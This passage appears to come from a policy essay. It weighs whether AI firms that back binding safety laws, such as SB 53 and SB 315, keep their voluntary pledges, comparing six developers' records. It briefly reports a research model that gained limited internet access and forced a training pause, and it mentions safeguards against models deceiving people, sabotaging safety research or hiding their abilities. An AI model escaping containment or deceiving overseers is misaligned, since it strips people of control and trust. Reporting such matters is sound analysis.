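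The Illinois endorsement is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. The bill imposed real duties, the legislature hadn't yet voted, and OpenAI could easily have asked for less. If 50% of sincere firms and 30% of insincere ones would have endorsed the bill, the endorsement raises the estimate back to about 45%. OpenAI has been more selective elsewhere. Lehane says it supports the independent audits in the Massachusetts bill, which falls short of endorsing the whole bill.

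Outsiders may eventually get better evidence from the California lawsuit against OpenAI, as they did from the litigation against Philip Morris. If the case reaches discovery, the company may have to hand over what its staff wrote about monitoring before the hack, and perhaps documents showing what its lobbyists hoped to get by asking for a stricter SB 53. A settlement could keep all of that private.

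## Do AI companies that back binding rules keep their own pledges better?

California's lawsuit may show how OpenAI treated its promises in private. Until then, outsiders can compare how well companies have kept their pledges. If asking for binding rules is a sign of sincerity, Anthropic and OpenAI should have done better than the large developers that fought such rules or stayed out of the debate. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are the obvious comparisons.

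### Where Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI stand

Google opposed California's SB 1047 in its own name, arguing that the bill would burden developers and that state oversight could fragment regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Google has since left most of the arguing to trade associations. TechNet, which represents Google, objected that SB 53 was too broad and that its reporting requirements could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. Groups with ties to Google called New York's RAISE Act too broad. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed Illinois's SB 315.

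While the European Union was writing its AI Act, Google wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule of that kind can make the final product less safe.

Meta has been the most consistent opponent. It lobbied against SB 1047, worked against the RAISE Act through three affiliated groups, and asked for federal law to override state laws. It also declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, so declining to sign freed it from fewer obligations than it might seem.

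The opposition had some effect. CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluations from both the RAISE Act and SB 53 before the bills became law. CSIS also finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that passed mostly copied existing industry practices.

xAI's record is the oddest. In 2024 Musk publicly supported SB 1047, but xAI has taken no public position on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. It signed only the EU code's chapter on safety and security.

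On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado to block the state's AI law. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, Colorado agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days after that, according to the Washington Legal Foundation commentary *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Colorado's lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement. The Colorado law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a company could consistently oppose it and support a law on catastrophic risk. The lawsuit therefore may not be a reversal of Musk's earlier position, though it looks like one.

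Microsoft is the hardest company to classify. The European Commission lists it as a signatory of the EU code. In 2026 it also agreed, as Google DeepMind and xAI did, to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models before release. Those agreements are voluntary, so they don't show what Microsoft thinks the law should require of every company.

| | EU code of practice | Position on binding safety rules |
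|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Cautiously favored SB 1047 after amendments, backed SB 53 and SB 315, circulated a weaker federal draft |
| OpenAI | Signed | Opposed SB 1047, lobbied against SB 53, backed SB 315 and federal audits |
| Google | Signed | Opposed SB 1047; its trade associations opposed SB 53 and SB 315 |
| Microsoft | Signed | Hard to place; agreed to voluntary federal testing |
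| Meta | Declined | Lobbied against SB 1047; its trade associations opposed the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter | Musk backed SB 1047; no public position on later state safety bills |

Signing the code is poor evidence of good conduct. The French company Mistral signed all of it and received the lowest safety score of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index.

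### How outsiders have scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* comes closest to measuring whether companies kept their promises. Its researchers took 30 yes-or-no questions word for word from the eight commitments of 2023. Two of them independently answered every question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest together.

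OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 questions, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22 and Meta 20. The average for all sixteen companies was 16. xAI had not signed the commitments.

The study measures what companies disclose as much as what they do. A company that guarded its models well but published nothing about it would get no credit. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting their models' *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a stolen model. Companies that made no images or audio got full marks on watermarking.

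The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent but less direct. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged the grades. The indicators cover safety practices whether or not a company had promised them. They also include each company's stance on safety legislation and whether it signed the EU code, so a company can raise its score by supporting rules.

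That circularity matters little. Both of those indicators are in the information-sharing category, and the companies rank in the same order as in the full index when that category is left out. The other five category grades average about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI, where 4.0 is an A.

The graders are not neutral, however. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. One panelist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, has fought OpenAI over several bills. OpenAI's grade may also be too high, since the index's evidence sheet lists the company as having no public stance on SB 53 even though it lobbied against the bill.

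Twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test models for catastrophic risks and what they will do if the tests find any. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

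Zhu also checked whether each company's announcement disclosed the changes. On a strict reading, the announcements failed to identify 64% of substantive changes, including new commitments. The share was 70% for changes that weakened commitments and 52% for those that strengthened them. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly as AI doubling the pace of research. It dropped that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

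A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of classification in Zhu's study, and no second person independently checked the results. Bias in Anthropic's favor seems unlikely, though, because the results for Anthropic are among the worst.

| | White House promises kept, to end of 2024 | Safety index score, July 2026 | Changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | 88% |
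| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | 94% |
| Google | 77% | 2.01 | 58% |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | 69% |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | 46% |
| xAI | Not scored | 0.65 | 65% |

### Does the ranking match support for rules?

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places both for keeping White House promises and in the safety index, but each ranking includes only five of the six companies. If the order were random, a given pair would have a one in ten chance of taking the top two places, and researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty. With only two supporters of binding rules, even a perfect result couldn't meet that threshold in a comparison of fewer than seven companies. The rankings also cover mostly the same companies, so they aren't independent tests.

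Anthropic and OpenAI also weakened their frameworks the most of the six companies, which would happen by chance one time in fifteen. Treating the other rankings as proof that supporters behave better would mean treating this one as proof of the opposite.

A better explanation is that strong frameworks have more in them to weaken, so a company can take back some of its promises and still have stricter ones than a company that never promised much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. After Anthropic weakened its framework in February 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel still gave Anthropic the highest grade of the nine companies.

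The timing also weakens the match between backing binding rules and keeping pledges. The White House study stops at the end of 2024. OpenAI had the best record at that point, but it had just helped to defeat SB 1047, the main safety bill, and it began backing stricter bills only later. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, and both scored well above average.

Being a leading developer may explain a company's record on its pledges better than lobbying does. The six highest scores in the White House study went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the most advanced developers. Such companies have more safety researchers, publish more about their work, and have more reason to take part in debates about legislation. Good scores and support for rules could therefore go together even if support is not a sign of sincerity.

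### Promises that are easy to check

In May 2024, many AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have done so. xAI first published a draft made up largely of placeholders and released a fuller version in August 2025, six months after its deadline, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but hadn't published frameworks by June 2026.

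Z.ai's record is a reason not to read too much into calls for strict rules. In October 2025 its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google signed it. Yet Z.ai didn't keep its promise to publish a safety framework, while Meta and Google, which opposed much weaker laws, did. A worldwide ban was very unlikely, so signing demanded little of Z.ai, whereas publishing a framework would have taken real work.

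Musk's support for SB 1047 was more impressive than Zhang's signature because the bill had a real chance of becoming law. Yet the later record of his company, xAI, is poor. In its August 2025 framework, the company said it wouldn't release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for programming.

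Gallagher also accuses Google of not following its framework, in which it promised new safety evaluations after a material increase in a model's performance. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the older model's evaluations applied to the update, then said it had run additional ones.

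Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused both supporters and opponents of regulation, so these accounts give only one side. The case against xAI is the clearest because xAI had promised a specific number. Vague promises are harder to prove broken, so a simple count of broken promises would favor companies that make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most frameworks are recent, that companies publish little about how they apply them, and that no standardized outside audits exist.

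How companies behave when keeping a promise hurts their business may be more revealing than their average scores. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced that choice in 2026.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model became dangerous in a specified way, it would have suitable safeguards in place or stop. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop. It moved the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following unless other companies do too.

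Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, justified the change by pointing to competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

Karnofsky has a serious point. Tests for dangerous capabilities often leave room for judgment, and employees who know a bad result would halt the company have a reason to interpret the results generously. But this is a better argument for having outsiders judge the tests than for removing the consequence of failing them. Anthropic asked in June for a law requiring outside evaluators. In February, it could have kept its promise to pause and hired one to decide when the promise applied.

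Kaplan's explanation would excuse a sincere firm that could no longer afford to keep its word. Anthropic wasn't obviously in that position, since its sales were running at $14 billion a year and it changed the policy before any test had forced it to stop. But leading AI developers depend on investors to pay for enormous training runs, and investors may leave quickly if a company falls behind. For this reason, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

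Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change instead of quietly ignoring its promise, but its account of the new policy was incomplete. Zhu counted 86 substantive changes and found that readers could not clearly identify 58 of them from the announcement. Even on a lenient reading, the announcement omitted 27.

Anthropic did not use SB 53, a law it had endorsed, to make its strictest promises enforceable. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Just before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of using its scaling policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

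Most company lawyers would have advised the same thing, because a detailed policy offers many ways to break the law by accident. If 60% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would take that advice, the decision should lower an observer's estimate from 50% only to 43%. (Those percentages are guesses.)

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and its organizers also cite the February decision. The signers include both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, as well as the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).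 The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The number of signatures shows how much trust the company has lost, but it doesn't add to the evidence about why Anthropic changed its policy. One signer, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. His signature is compatible with that ranking, since Anthropic's grade was a C+.

### OpenAI stops some of its work and dismisses three researchers

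OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers noted that OpenAI's framework now allows the company to relax requirements in response to competitors. Yet OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work within three months of that finding's publication in July.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). The company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the measures it took, which included cutting off live internet access during such training.

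No law required either pause. Shortly before the second, Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI didn't "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start slowing down. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI*, contrasts this with Dario Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate. Altman also said OpenAI now wrote safety cases (structured arguments that a plan is safe) before training runs it expected to make its models much more capable.

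The pauses are better evidence than Altman's statement because they delayed valuable work, but they are still not very strong evidence. The Hugging Face hack had exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and political pressure, and a second accident could have been disastrous for its business, so even a company that cared only about profit might well have stopped for two weeks to repair its containment. OpenAI also chose when each pause ended.

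OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers points the other way. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

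Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Even a sincere company may fire people for improperly sharing legitimate secrets. But when no law enforces a company's promise, employees who can object or warn an outside evaluator are one of the few checks on whether the company keeps it. If the dismissals frighten the remaining staff, OpenAI's pledges will be less reliable, even if the dismissals were justified.

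Suppose that 5% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would end up in such a dispute. An observer who thought a company 50% likely to be sincere should then lower that to 33% after a dispute. If an independent investigation found that the researchers had only been doing their jobs, the percentage for insincere companies would have to be many times the percentage for sincere ones. If it found that the researchers had leaked trade secrets for personal reasons, the two percentages would be nearly equal.

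### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company's safety framework called for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

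OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

Nathan Calvin read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks without help. California's attorney general declined to say whether he was investigating, and his November lawsuit is based on other laws.

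Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on how a court would read its framework, but the episode bears on the company's sincerity even if it would win. OpenAI wrote the framework, noticed a problem with the wording, and resolved it in its own favor in the report that accompanied the release. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could have corrected the text beforehand. A company that took the promise seriously would probably have done so, though it might have missed the problem until the last moment if it was overworked.

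Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The law is indeed undemanding, since it lets each company choose its own promises. This also limits what a conviction would prove. Anthropic's thin compliance framework is harder to violate than OpenAI's more specific one, so a clean record under SB 53 may reflect how carefully a company wrote its framework rather than how carefully it acted.

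### Dropping a promise and asking for a law instead

Anthropic once promised to pause alone, and now it asks governments to restrain everyone. In the earlier race between two companies, a sincere firm with a hasty rival might make the same change once its money ran out.

An insincere firm would drop the promise sooner, once being hasty became more profitable. It might still ask for the law, because it too earns more when both companies are cautious than when both are hasty. Either kind of firm might therefore drop its promise and call for regulation.

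A dropped promise is weaker evidence of insincerity when competition is fierce. In an invented example, fierce competition would lead 50% of sincere firms and 90% of insincere ones to drop an expensive promise. An observer who starts at even odds should then put the chance that a firm is sincere at 36% after seeing it drop the promise. If competition were milder, and only 10% of sincere firms but 80% of insincere ones would drop the promise, that chance would be 11%. A firm that wants to be forgiven for dropping a promise therefore has a reason to describe its market as fiercely competitive.

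OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against the most desperate descriptions of competition between AI developers, since they show that a leading developer can stop important work for a week or two without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research is similar evidence. Neither example shows that a company could withstand a six-month pause.

A company that can't promise to stop alone can still promise to be cautious whenever its rivals are. If a rival is hasty, this promise requires nothing, so sincere and insincere firms look the same. If the rival is cautious, keeping the promise means accepting a profit of 6 in the earlier race instead of the 8 that haste would bring, so outsiders can start to learn which firms are sincere.

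Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to pause AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of this support depends on many companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies has said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. These conditions are so unlikely to be met that the companies' support resembles backing a bill that has no chance of passing.

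A narrower promise would be more convincing. For example, a company could promise to stop training its largest models for 30 days whenever two named competitors had done the same and the same outside evaluator had confirmed both pauses. Competitors could meet that condition, so an insincere company would risk having to stop. The condition would also ensure that a sincere company didn't have to stop alone.
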